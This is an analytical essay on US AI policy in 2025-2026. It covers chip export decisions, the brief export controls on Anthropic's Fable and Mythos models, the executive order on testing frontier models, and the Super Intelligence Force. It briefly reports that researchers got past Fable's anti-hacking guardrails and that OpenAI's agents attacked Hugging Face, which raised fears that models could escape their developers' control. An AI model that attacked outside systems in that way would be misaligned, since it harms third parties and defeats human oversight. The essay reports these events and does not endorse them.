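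*White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026), an analysis for the law firm Holland & Knight, lists the framework's priorities as child safety, community protections, free speech, innovation, workforce readiness and limited federal override of state laws. It also notes the framework's warnings against vague standards and open-ended liability. Nearly all of this concerns existing uses of AI. Lawyers write such summaries for clients with products to sell, so the emphasis may partly be the lawyers' own.

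DLA Piper's *White House releases the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the topics in the framework, which dates from March, a few weeks before Mythos. Reducing national security concerns is one item among many, alongside scams, children's safety and the price of electricity. In May, Kratsios said the framework had already called for the government to be able to test frontier models, and he was probably referring to that item.

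## What decisions on chip and model exports reveal

Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio could all sign the Action Plan because most of its recommendations made sense whatever they expected from AI. Export decisions look like a better test of those expectations. When the Commerce Department decides whether to license a chip for a Chinese buyer, officials are judging how much a rival's computing power matters, and commentators often infer their beliefs about AI from the decision.

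The usual reasoning is that a government will keep its chips from rivals if it expects AI to be decisive within years, and will sell them if it expects a long contest for customers. A Brookings essay applied this reasoning to Trump's looser chip policy and argued that the policy may be right if superintelligence isn't imminent. It also cited *Chip War* author Chris Miller, who traced Biden's 2022 chip controls to the National Security Council's conclusion that advanced chips would drive progress in AI.

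In that case, someone who had studied the decision reported the belief behind it. Inferring the beliefs of Trump's officials from their decisions is riskier, because a trade bargain, a company's lobbying, distrust of China or fear of hackers could have led to the same decisions.

### The end of the diffusion rule

Biden's Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, days before he left office. According to the law firm Steptoe, it would have required licences worldwide for certain advanced chips and put the first export controls on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, Trump's Commerce Department announced it would rescind the rule.

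The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the rescission in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) by saying the rule would burden companies and offend dozens of "second-tier" countries. Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told his staff not to enforce the rule. He promised to share American AI with trusted countries and keep it from adversaries. On the same day, the bureau warned companies about the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips and of letting American chips be used to train Chinese models.

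Officials of either view could have supported these decisions. Someone who expected superintelligence by 2030 might have wanted friendly countries to build as many data centres as possible, or feared that chips would leak through them to China. Kessler also made a point of rejecting Biden's "ill-conceived" policies, which an official might want to do whatever they expected from AI.

### Two reversals on the H20

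Nvidia designed its H20 chip for the Chinese market to stay within Biden's export limits. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, noted that the chip's memory bandwidth (how fast it can move data) makes it useful for running AI models at scale. The administration blocked H20 exports in April 2025 and allowed them in July, when it also moved to let AMD sell its own China chip.

Officials are unlikely to have changed their minds about the future of AI twice in so short a time. *Phenomenal World* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, personally lobbied Trump to drop the ban, arguing that America was better off if China depended on American chips than if it had none. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* recounts that Lutnick then defended the sales by saying the H20 was only Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip.

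Lutnick's defence is compatible with the transformative view, since a person can think that the best chips, but not the fourth-best, will decide the century. The other common defence is harder to reconcile with that view, because the benefit it describes takes years to arrive. According to Asia Society, proponents of looser controls wanted to keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia's software so that they would not help Huawei build an alternative. The government also arranged to take a share of Nvidia's revenue, which would be odd for anyone who thought the H20 could decide a contest between great powers.

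Some opponents of the sales did base their case on how powerful AI would become. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* argued that once AI agents do AI research, the capacity to run models largely determines how fast a country's AI improves. By that argument, the H20's weakness at training hardly matters, because the chip is good at running models.

Officials could oppose the sales without believing that near-term AI would be transformative. An official who thinks of AI as a good tool for planners and codebreakers has reason to keep it from a hostile army. Even ITIF (2025), a think tank that argued against the H20 ban because it would create openings for Chinese competitors, agreed that the government should keep advanced chips out of China's military systems.

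### Ball's export order

On 23 July 2025, the day he launched the Action Plan, Trump signed the order *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (White House, 2025). Its stated purposes are to strengthen ties with allies and reduce other countries' dependence on adversaries' AI. Trump gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up an export programme, which it launched on 21 October. Under the programme, groups of companies would offer foreign buyers a complete package of chips, models, data systems and cloud services, with help from bodies such as the Export-Import Bank.

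This is the policy that best fits the view of AI as a market contest. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* names Dean Ball as the order's primary staff author. Ball expects superintelligence, but anyone inferring his beliefs from this policy would have counted him among the AGI sceptics.

He told The Cognitive Revolution that the government should use AI to maximise American power, and that the best way to do this was to help the world economy grow and bring other countries in. On trips abroad after leaving the White House, he found that people, especially Europeans, worried that Americans would turn the models off when they got angry. He thinks a country expecting enormous change has all the more reason to settle who its partners are beforehand.

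Critics writing in AI Frontiers disputed the market argument for exports. Supporters often cite 5G, where Huawei won customers worldwide while American firms had no package to offer. The critics argued that a country with Huawei's 5G equipment has to use Huawei's software, but a buyer of Nvidia chips can run any model on them, including a Chinese one, so the sale may create little lasting loyalty. People who agree about how powerful AI will be could still disagree about whether chip sales create loyalty.

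Ball is a weaker counterexample on China, because the order was about selling to friendly countries. He had wanted a worldwide licensing rule for AI chips in the Action Plan, and in November 2025 he urged Congress to tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. In his testimony, *Export Control Loopholes*, Ball (2025) argued that Washington had begun to deny China advanced chips but not "the machines that make the machines". He said that Huawei makes all its AI chips with lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, and that Chinese firms stockpile some of these machines or divert them from making the older chips for which the Dutch allow them. If diplomacy failed, he wanted the United States to restrict foreign tools that contain American technology.

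Ball pointed out in the same testimony that Sacks, who had called AGI overhyped three months earlier, also saw these Dutch machines as a threat to American leadership in chips. The two men disagreed about what AI would become, but both worried about the machines because a strong Chinese chip industry is bad for the United States under either forecast.

Ball was more guarded about selling AI chips to China. He said that whether the controls were wise was open to vigorous debate, and that they could cause Nvidia and AMD to lose the worldwide base of developers behind their lead. He had also told 80,000 Hours that he was very concerned about a US–China war over AI. China's leaders did not seem to him especially AGI-pilled, and he thought the situation could become dangerous if they changed their minds late and felt far behind. He did not apply this to chip sales, but someone could take it as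 a reason not to deprive China of computing power, and a stronger one if they expected AI to be more powerful.

### The H200

In the autumn of 2025, chip policy became linked to trade talks. Contrary Research, a venture firm's research arm, described a deal that eased American tariffs and delayed China's restrictions on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. The deal did not change chip controls. Three days later Trump said China could buy older Nvidia chips but not the best ones, and four days after that he was reportedly about to ban even the scaled-down chips. In December he allowed sales of the H200 to China.

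Allowing H200 sales to China was a much bigger concession than allowing the H20. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations briefing called the H200 the best chip of Nvidia's previous generation and said it was nine times over the export control limit and six times better than the best chip China could then get, presumably the H20. Its lead over Huawei's 910C is smaller, with about 32 percent more processing power and 50 percent more memory bandwidth, according to AI Frontiers. Trump still withheld Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) dates the formal rule to 13 January 2026, and CSIS's *Export Controls* describes officials approving H200s and a comparable AMD chip case by case.

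The same speaker said that China did not plan to make a chip as good as the H200 for two years. If so, the sales might give Chinese companies two years of computing power that their own industry could not supply. If AI transforms economies over twenty or thirty years, as electricity did, that is a small advantage, and training a generation of Chinese programmers on Nvidia's software might well outweigh it. If the decisive systems arrive by 2029, two years could be most of the race, and the benefit of the programmers' loyalty would come too late to affect it. Some analysts cited by CSIS are also concerned that making H200s for China may use factory capacity that could have produced chips for American customers.

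So the market-share case for selling H200s only works well if AI takes a long time to become transformative. It is unclear whether that case persuaded Trump. Ball told 80,000 Hours that Trump was less of a China hawk than people outside Republican politics assume, and that he wanted a lasting deal more than he wanted to "beat" China. Beijing had just shown that it could use rare earths as leverage, so a president who wanted calm on trade had a reason to offer chips whatever he thought of AI.

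Some people have also long doubted export controls in general. James Lewis argued in *H200* that controls make a rival's programme more expensive without giving the United States a worthwhile advantage, and that they push China to build its own industry. As a precedent, he cited the 1990s controls on fast computers, which buyers got round by linking slower ones. An official who accepted this argument could expect AGI in 2028 and still see little point in the ban.

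Chip sales to China were apparently small by the middle of 2026 because Beijing held its companies back. Ball thought this was partly due to national pride in a home-grown chip industry, and guessed that firms such as DeepSeek and Alibaba were begging for access. He believed some H200s were being sold. American officials could not be sure in December 2025 how Beijing would respond, so the low sales are not evidence of what they believed then. The low sales do hurt the plan to keep China dependent on American chips, which required China to buy them.

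### Eighteen days of controls on Fable and Mythos

In June 2026 the administration restricted a model instead of a chip. Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with guardrails against hacking, on 9 June. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials on 11 June that its researchers had got past the guardrails. At least five other companies also called officials. An Anthropic source said the government phoned at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

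Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from Fable and Mythos. Anthropic could not effectively check its users' nationality, as Fortune explained, so it switched the models off for everyone.

Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw the models itself, and the letter came more than four hours after the call. Ball was therefore imprecise when he complained on The Cognitive Revolution that officials had imposed global controls with 90 minutes' notice. His larger point still holds, because allied countries had no warning that they could lose a leading American model overnight. Officials told Politico that the controls were a last resort after hours of begging, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. NDTV's *Inside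 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* lists Bessent, Cairncross and Lutnick among those who tried to persuade the company, and Kessler joined some of the discussions.

Lutnick's letter used export controls in a way nobody had before, treating remote access to software as an export even when no code or technology was transferred. The Commerce Department had long told companies that such access was not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Lutnick justified the ban, which also covered Canadians and Britons, partly with a rule against helping military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia. Thirteen months earlier, his department had abandoned controls on model weights as too burdensome.

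The officials' explanations do not show that Mythos had converted the administration to the transformative view. One told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set, and that any model at that level would need to go through the administration until the government's own defences were ready. That is a concern about hacking, which an official could hold without any opinion on AGI.

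*White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported a suspicion that a China-linked group had already used Mythos. Ball found this unconvincing. He said the company was SK Telecom of South Korea, which had received access in an expansion Anthropic had announced weeks earlier, and he asked why officials had not raised it on the Friday. He attributed the decision to real security fears, a lack of knowledge about frontier AI and the administration's bad relations with Anthropic, but couldn't judge how much each mattered. He thought officials had simply grabbed the tool most likely to get the model off the market. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) also blamed haste and personality clashes.

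Lutnick exempted some trusted American organisations from the Mythos restrictions on 26 June, and his letter of 30 June, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), lifted the remaining controls. A government that believed it was keeping a decisive technology from its rivals would probably not have lifted them after eighteen days, even with better guardrails.

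People's positions on exports are also a very poor guide to their beliefs about AI. Sacks, who had mocked predictions of a rapid take-off, publicly defended the controls and said officials had issued them reluctantly. Ball, who expected superintelligence, thought they betrayed the Action Plan. Lutnick defended selling H20 chips to China, then signed a letter that kept Canadians from accessing Fable.

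### Which decisions need a disagreement about AI's power

By June 2026 the administration was licensing H200 chips for China while briefly denying its allies access to the chatbot Fable. Officials who agreed completely about AI could have made both decisions, because the circumstances were different. The chips were part of a long negotiation with Beijing and Nvidia, and Fable came up on a Thursday night as a security emergency. A single forecast about AI would not explain both decisions on its own, since someone who thought AI decisive would have kept the chips and someone who thought it an ordinary product would have left Fable on sale.

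All five decisions can be explained without a disagreement about how powerful AI will become. The export order and the end of the diffusion rule are the weakest evidence of one, as Ball's part in the order shows. The H20 reversals follow Huang's lobbying more closely than any change in expectations about AI, and fear of hacking is enough to explain the June controls.

The decision to sell the H200 comes closest to revealing a view of how soon AI will be transformative. The chip was powerful enough that anyone who expected decisive AI before 2030 should have found the sale alarming, and the usual public defence of such sales assumes a long contest. Krishnan made that assumption openly in August 2025, when he dismissed the idea that AGI was imminent. But Trump made the H200 decision, and he has given no comparable forecast.

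## Anonymous accounts of the 2026 fight over testing frontier models

The fight over whether the government should test frontier models led to one signed order and many anecdotes, most of them from officials and executives who spoke to reporters anonymously. These sources described in detail who called the president and when, but said much less about how powerful anyone expected AI to become.

### From the Mythos alarm to the May draft

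An official told Politico, in an interview quoted by The Daily Beast, that White House officials knew about Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026, two months before Anthropic gave a few organisations access to it. By April, officials feared what it could do to critical infrastructure. A senior official later told the Wall Street Journal that Mythos had been a "red flashing light" that prompted days of round-the-clock calls.

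Officials responded by planning an executive order that would ask companies to show the government new models before releasing them. TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026), a summary of Politico's reporting, gives the fullest account of the preparation. At the end of April, the office of Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, began meeting OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others, separately and together. Its lawyer asked company representatives to sign non-disclosure agreements, and the companies marked the wording they could not accept. The Journal's sources described months of negotiation, probably because they also counted discussions inside the White House.

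The draft order never went through the usual review by other agencies. Ball had sent those agencies the Action Plan in pieces for comment, even though the plan was not binding. Skipping this step made late objections likely, some of them from people who minded being left out.

On 5 May the Commerce Department separately reached agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to give CAISI, its testing body, early access to their models. When Lutnick renamed the body in 2025, he said innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", Platformer recalled. Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* reported that a few days after the announcement, CAISI's staff were told to take the web page down and given no explanation.

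Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, added to the confusion by saying that future AI models might go through a process "just like an FDA drug". Wiles and Sacks quickly played this down, and Hassett later told CNBC that nobody wanted a giant new bureaucracy. Wiles, who rarely spoke publicly about AI, opened an account on X and wrote that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers", as Bloomberg Government's *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won’t Pick Winners in AI Race* (2026) reported. Her statement did not address what AI would become.

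Officials also disagreed about who should do the testing. Cairncross's office proposed a large evaluation centre under the director of national intelligence, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. Commerce officials replied that companies would stop cooperating voluntarily if intelligence agencies ran the tests, and that other countries would see the results as a weapon. People involved called the dispute a "knife fight". Both sides already thought the models dangerous enough to test, so different forecasts don't explain the dispute. Each side wanted the work to go to the kind of agency it trusted, and Commerce was defending a programme it already had.

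Sacks did not dispute what the new models could do either. In May he told Fox Business that Chinese and other models would have advanced cyber capabilities "within the next six months or so", which is close to Bessent's estimate of the American lead. He concluded that the country should strengthen its computer systems at once, and that what American laboratories did was not the real issue. Bessent also wanted stronger systems, but he wanted to see the laboratories' models first.

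### Sacks's call

Trump planned to sign the order on 21 May in front of a group of chief executives. The White House called off the signing about three hours beforehand, when some of them were already on planes to Washington. One official told Lawfare that Sacks had phoned the president that morning "unbeknownst to anybody" and derailed it.

Earlier in the week Sacks had attended briefings on the order and reportedly indicated that he would not oppose it, according to Fortune (2026). He then told Trump he feared that voluntary vetting would become a licensing regime in practice. He presumably meant that banks, insurers or federal buyers might shun any model that had skipped the test, leaving companies little choice but to take it. This argument is about how rules expand, so someone could make it whether or not they expected AGI within five years.

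*Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026) attributes its account of the call to a senior White House official and two other people. The Journal later reported that Wiles had given colleagues the same account, and that the cancellation had surprised and displeased her and Bessent.

The call may have mattered less than they thought. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI also spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, and that the main reason for the delay was that Trump "just hates regulation". Trump himself said he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Sacks was probably pushing a president who was already reluctant. Blaming an adviser who had left his post was more convenient for Wiles's side than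 saying that the president disagreed with them.

Companies had narrower complaints. The draft let the government see a model up to 90 days before release, a period several AI executives thought was too long. One industry source asked what the Treasury knew about software vulnerabilities and why it had a leading role in finding and fixing them. There was also doubt about whether a company that had shared a model with Washington could still show it to allied governments for their own tests.

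A person who welcomed the cancellation told Axios that the order was unnecessary and "just something doomers wanted". Few other remarks from that week concerned AI's power. This one suggests that the speaker thought fears about AI were overblown, though "doomers" may only have been an insult for people who favor regulation.

### What Trump signed on 2 June

Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross revived the order within two weeks. According to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, aides worked through the weekend, and Trump approved a revised version on Monday 1 June after a meeting that Sacks joined by telephone. Executives at several of the largest AI companies had told officials that models would keep getting more powerful, so the administration could not put off a decision forever.

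The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The agencies also had to design a voluntary scheme in which a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help choose which "trusted partners", such as power grid operators, get the model early.

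The order counts the 30 days back from the day the developer plans to give the model to other trusted partners. That may be weeks before public release, the date most reports used. The order also states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

The order also puts the Treasury in charge of forming a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to find software flaws and organise repairs. It lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among those that should get better defences, and directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. These measures make sense as a response to Mythos. The order does not mention AGI, superintelligence or job losses, and it uses hacking ability as the test of a model's importance.

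Anonymous sources on both sides claimed victory. The two officials who spoke to WIRED described the signing as a win for Wiles over Sacks's resistance. A source who spoke to Axios for *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) said that Sacks had secured the 30-day window, kept the scheme voluntary when others wanted it compulsory, and limited it to advanced models. With Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council, he had also pushed for the clause against licensing. Both accounts can be true, since Wiles got an order and Sacks got most of the limits he wanted. However, one of the officials who spoke to Politico said that the May version was also voluntary, so Sacks's allies may be crediting him with winning a voluntary scheme when he only had to defend it. Axios reported that the May version had stricter requirements.

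The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet published the same day, presents the order as the "right balance" between innovation and security. The White House denied that it was overseeing models. In a social media post quoted by the law firm King & Spalding, it said such overreach would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

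### CAISI after the order

CAISI does not appear in the order. The order gives the work to the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency, which must consult other officials, including the commerce secretary, acting through the head of the standards agency that houses CAISI. This was a demotion on paper for CAISI, which had announced testing agreements with three companies a month earlier.

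It is less clear whether anyone removed CAISI from the text. The Next Web reported that the May draft would have given CAISI a formal mandate. But the officials who spoke to WIRED said that little of substance changed apart from the review period, and GigaLaw's *Trump Signs Executive Order Giving Government Preview of AI Models*, citing a draft obtained by the Washington Post, also found the two versions largely the same. There may have been several drafts, and CAISI could have lost its mandate in an earlier one.

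Lutnick does not seem to have fought hard for a place in the order. He took little part in the process, partly because CAISI already gave him early access to new models, according to WIRED's *The Trump Administration Is at War With Itself Over AI Regulation*. CAISI's staff then spent weeks working with Anthropic's engineers on the safeguards that let Fable 5 return after the June export controls. CAISI's head, Chris Fall, resigned abruptly in July, and Arvind Raman took over as acting director, WIRED reported.

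By October the voluntary reviews were running inside the Commerce Department after all. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that they had covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI, and now Google. Commerce, which had the staff and working relationships, kept much of the job, though another agency sets the threshold.

### The three camps Politico described

In late May Politico published an account of the dispute that other outlets have repeated since. Its main sources, according to Start Magazine, were two senior White House officials and one other person close to the administration. They said Sacks was among those who wanted light rules so that companies could compete with China. Hegseth, the defence secretary, and Emil Michael, his under secretary for research and engineering, wanted tighter restrictions on models like Mythos. Wiles and Bessent took a middle position,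 asking companies to show the government their models voluntarily, and Cairncross was trying to satisfy everyone.

One of the officials seems to have supported the cancelled order or worked on it. This person said of the companies that "we did get an agreement from all of them" and still hoped to persuade Trump. An official in that position benefits from presenting the order as a midpoint between two extremes, because it then looks like the reasonable compromise. The Daily Beast also reports that an official admitted Wiles was trying to "straddle the middle line" but was more hawkish than that.

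Sacks's view of AI's power is the best documented of the group, mostly through his public statements. He called AGI overhyped in 2025 but accepted by May 2026 that models would soon be good at hacking. Fortune described him as seeing a "potentially existential" race with China. This is weak evidence that he saw AI as more than just another product, because the description is the reporter's summary and countries can also fear losing an industrial race. The anonymous sources' comments about Sacks were almost all about regulation.

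The Journal also reported on Sacks's business interests. When he became czar, the Office of Government Ethics required his venture firm to sell some but not all of its AI holdings, and the firm still has stakes in Musk's SpaceX and many AI start-ups. Some officials privately researched whether he could profit from blocking regulation. The Journal did not report that they found anything, and these officials had just lost the dispute to him. Sacks had consistently argued against heavy regulation since taking office, so his intervention in May does not need a financial explanation.

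The evidence about Hegseth's and Michael's views is thinner. One official called them "AI hawks who are afraid of it" and said they wanted to keep the technology from China. This account is second-hand, and the Pentagon declined to comment. Someone can also fear that China will use a particular model to hack American systems without believing that AI will soon do most human work.

Their position may also have had to do with Anthropic. The Pentagon had declared the company a supply chain risk after it refused to give the military unrestricted access to its models, and Hegseth had openly expressed disdain for it. Tight rules for "Mythos-type" models would have applied to Anthropic first.

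Other reports cast doubt on the camp in which Politico placed Michael. WIRED's sources said days later that the Pentagon had played a secondary role in the order and that Michael mostly wanted it to get early access to frontier models. In October Curi put him alongside Sacks, as someone wary that regulation or a slowdown would reduce competition among AI companies. He may have changed his mind, or he may have wanted all along for the military to have the best models, China not to have them, and companies to be free to build more. The labels "hawk" and "accelerationist" fit different parts of that position, but neither shows when he expects AGI.

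The reports match Bessent's public statements that he was worried about banks. The Journal's sources said he feared that AI-led cyberattacks could severely disrupt the banking system, which is his responsibility as treasury secretary. His clash with Cairncross was about speed and jurisdiction, and Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues (2026) traced it to the administration's first response to Mythos.

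Wiles's position is less clear because no source gives her own view of where AI is heading. She took up the subject after Bessent raised the financial danger. She is also a political strategist, and it was an election year in which most Americans, according to polls cited by the Journal, opposed data centres in their communities. She could have had good reasons to want some oversight even if she did not expect AI to improve.

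### Near-daily meetings and a regulator that stalled

Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a syndicated copy of the Journal's mid-September report, contains the best anonymous evidence that some officials' beliefs about AI had changed. It reports that over the previous six months, officials had grown concerned about how far the technology had come and how little the administration had scrutinised it at first. Wiles, Bessent and others had met almost daily since the May dispute to discuss risks and possible guardrails, and they spoke regularly with Sam Altman of OpenAI and executives at Anthropic.

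The discussions had also widened. In July OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, which made officials fear that models could get out of control. The White House team looked at how rogue developers or foreign states might attack water and power utilities, a concern that Vance shared. As the discussions turned to biological weapons, health officials joined some meetings, and the NSA and the CIA took part in some evaluations.

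The officials who feared in September that AI systems could escape their developers' control were worried about a danger the Action Plan did not mention. That suggests their view of what AI could do had changed. Their fear still falls short of the view that near-term AI will be transformative, since uncontrolled software can do great damage even if it can't do an accountant's job.

Some of the aides had to learn about AI on the job and asked people in the industry how it worked. Ball had noticed the same thing in 2025. Those aides may not have formed a view yet on how transformative near-term AI would be, so they could hardly disagree about it.

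Some officials wanted an industry-funded organisation that would set standards and prevent harm, but the near-daily meetings did not produce one. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed the organisation, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms. Many executives liked the idea, but Zuckerberg, Musk and Jensen Huang of Nvidia did not, and each told Trump so separately. They worried about who would choose its members and whether it would concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Trump did not agree to set it up.

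Executives on both sides had money at stake, so their positions are poor evidence of what they thought AI would do. Meta and xAI compete with the three companies that Zuckerberg and his allies thought would dominate the regulator, and Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone who builds AI. But the larger companies might have gained from rules they helped to write. Vance said that so many AI companies begging for regulation felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse". Officials who repeated the executives' arguments may have reached the same conclusion for different reasons.

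That Monday, Trump said the only regulation AI needed was a strong and smart president. Hours later he called Huang, who was on stage at a live recording of the podcast Sacks co-hosts, and told the audience, "The robots will not be taking over." His aides had begun to worry about the danger but had had little luck convincing him that AI had significant downsides. A senior official said Trump was "interested" in AI but "doesn't use it all the time".

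The Journal's sources were probably mostly officials who kept losing to Sacks, since they knew what Wiles told colleagues in private and described her side's frustrations at length. They stood to gain from a story in which well-informed aides tried to protect the country and an investor with AI holdings kept stopping them. Their account of the meetings is still plausible, and officials' admission that the administration did too little at first is awkward for them too.

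### Commerce and the White House technology office

A quarrel between Lutnick's department and Kratsios's office became visible at a G20 innovation meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September. Curi (2026), in *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop*, reported that the two were competing for influence over AI policy. Kratsios ran the first day, interviewing Musk, Hassabis and Zuckerberg by video. Lutnick ran the second, with Huang, Altman and others on stage, and told Axios he had invited people "only in person".

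An unnamed source described OSTP as an office of "thinkers" without Commerce's regulatory powers, which fits Ball's description. One source said that Musk would have come in person if the two offices had coordinated better, but another said that he had always planned to appear by video. Sources also complained that Kratsios had brought up data centres after officials had agreed to avoid the subject before the midterm elections.

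None of these complaints concerns AI's power, so the quarrel does not appear to be between believers in AGI and sceptics. The White House called the report fake news, and Kratsios said "We're one team". The rivalry also involved real policy questions, including the proposed FINRA-like body and a replacement for Biden's diffusion rule. The White House had finished but not published the model-review framework that the June order required. Sacks told the G20 ministers that he opposed a new regulator because there was already "a thicket of laws that apply to AI".

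### The accord and the task force

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed a voluntary accord. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding. Officials thought the accord could have some force without a new law, because a company that misled its board or investors about its controls might face action under securities law.

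Trump signed an order the same day that adopted "super intelligence" as the term for artificial intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. His use of the term includes existing chatbots and agents. The Justice Department set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force that autumn, and its stated concerns were fraud, foreign states and criminal organisations misusing "SI", according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). An official who now speaks of superintelligence may just be following the president's order.

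Trump has also described AI as potentially bigger than the Industrial Revolution and the internet. Taken literally, this is a larger claim than anything in the Action Plan and is close to the transformative view. But he gave no date, and he uses superlatives freely. He seems to think AI will have enormous effects and be easy to control, which doesn't quite fit any of Politico's three camps.

On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a Super Intelligence Force with 120 days to report. Fortune reported in *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) that the force would consult consumers, religious organisations and infrastructure operators as well as AI companies. Its members include most of the people who had been fighting since May. Vance, Hegseth and Bessent belong to it, according to Carter (2026) in *Trump announces 'Super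 Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. Michael is a vice chair, along with Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. Sacks takes part from outside, and the force reports its findings to Trump and Wiles.

*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the Force had adopted its charter by 15 October. The Force also asked the president's science council to study cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability", according to *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) in RedState, a partisan conservative outlet. The Action Plan had already called for research on AI control. Sacks and Kratsios lead the council, and Huang and Zuckerberg are members, so people who had argued against new rules will help decide how serious the risks are.

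Kupor has explained his thinking more openly than the other members. He told Curi that the worst mistake would be to "assume a static set of knowledge" and write rules that backfire. He could hold this view because he thinks AI is changing too quickly for rules, or because he dislikes rules. In a CNBC interview reported in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he said that the government would not just wait for companies to vouch for their own work, but that slowing down would not stop America's adversaries. He told Curi there was "no daylight" between the president and anyone else on the need to win. He gave no estimate of how capable the systems would become.

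In its early work, the Force told laboratories to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate a failure to take responsibility (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reported that on 12 November Michael, whom officials had once described to Politico as afraid of AI, spoke about progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents. The members also discussed how to let banks and utilities report cyberattacks on them without legal trouble.

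On 3 December the accord's signatories agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The controls should "monitor the alignment of models" so that the models do not enter computer systems in unexpected ways. Safety researchers have used that language for years, and in this White House statement it refers to a problem that had already happened at Hugging Face. The Force's report to Trump is due in February 2027. Its reported subjects are AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the cost of excessive regulation, but not how capable AI is likely to become.

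## Ball's criticism of the administration and officials' replies

In September 2025 Ball still spoke warmly of the people he had just left. He told 80,000 Hours that Trump was "a political genius", and the next day he published reflections on working at the White House in his newsletter. Five months later, according to SmarterX, he called a Pentagon decision "a psychotic power grab" and "almost certainly illegal". He broke with the administration mainly because he objected to how officials used their power over AI companies and thought few of them understood the technology. He also expected a little more from AI by then, but that was not the main reason.

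### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The decision concerned a contract from June 2024, under Biden, that let the Pentagon use Anthropic's Claude models for classified work. Anthropic had ruled out using them for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that find and kill targets with no human involved. The Trump administration expanded the deal in July 2025 and accepted both limits. Ball was at OSTP then but says he had no part in it. He told Persuasion, an online magazine, that Emil Michael reopened the terms that autumn.

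In late February 2026 the Pentagon said it would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would keep the company's products out of military contracts. Hegseth also said he would stop military contractors from having "any commercial relations" with the company. Taken literally, this would have cut Anthropic off from the firms that sell it chips and cloud computing, and forced Nvidia, Google and Amazon to give up their stakes in it.

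Ball replied on 2 March in Hyperdimensional's *Clawed*. He conceded that officials had a point, since it does not sound right for a private company to limit what the military does with technology. But defence contracts routinely set such limits. A supplier may certify a fighter jet only for certain conditions, or sell a communications system that the buyer can't use in certain countries. Ball thought Anthropic's limits felt more like policy than technical limits of this kind, and that the military probably should not agree to policy limits. However, it had agreed to Anthropic's limits twice.

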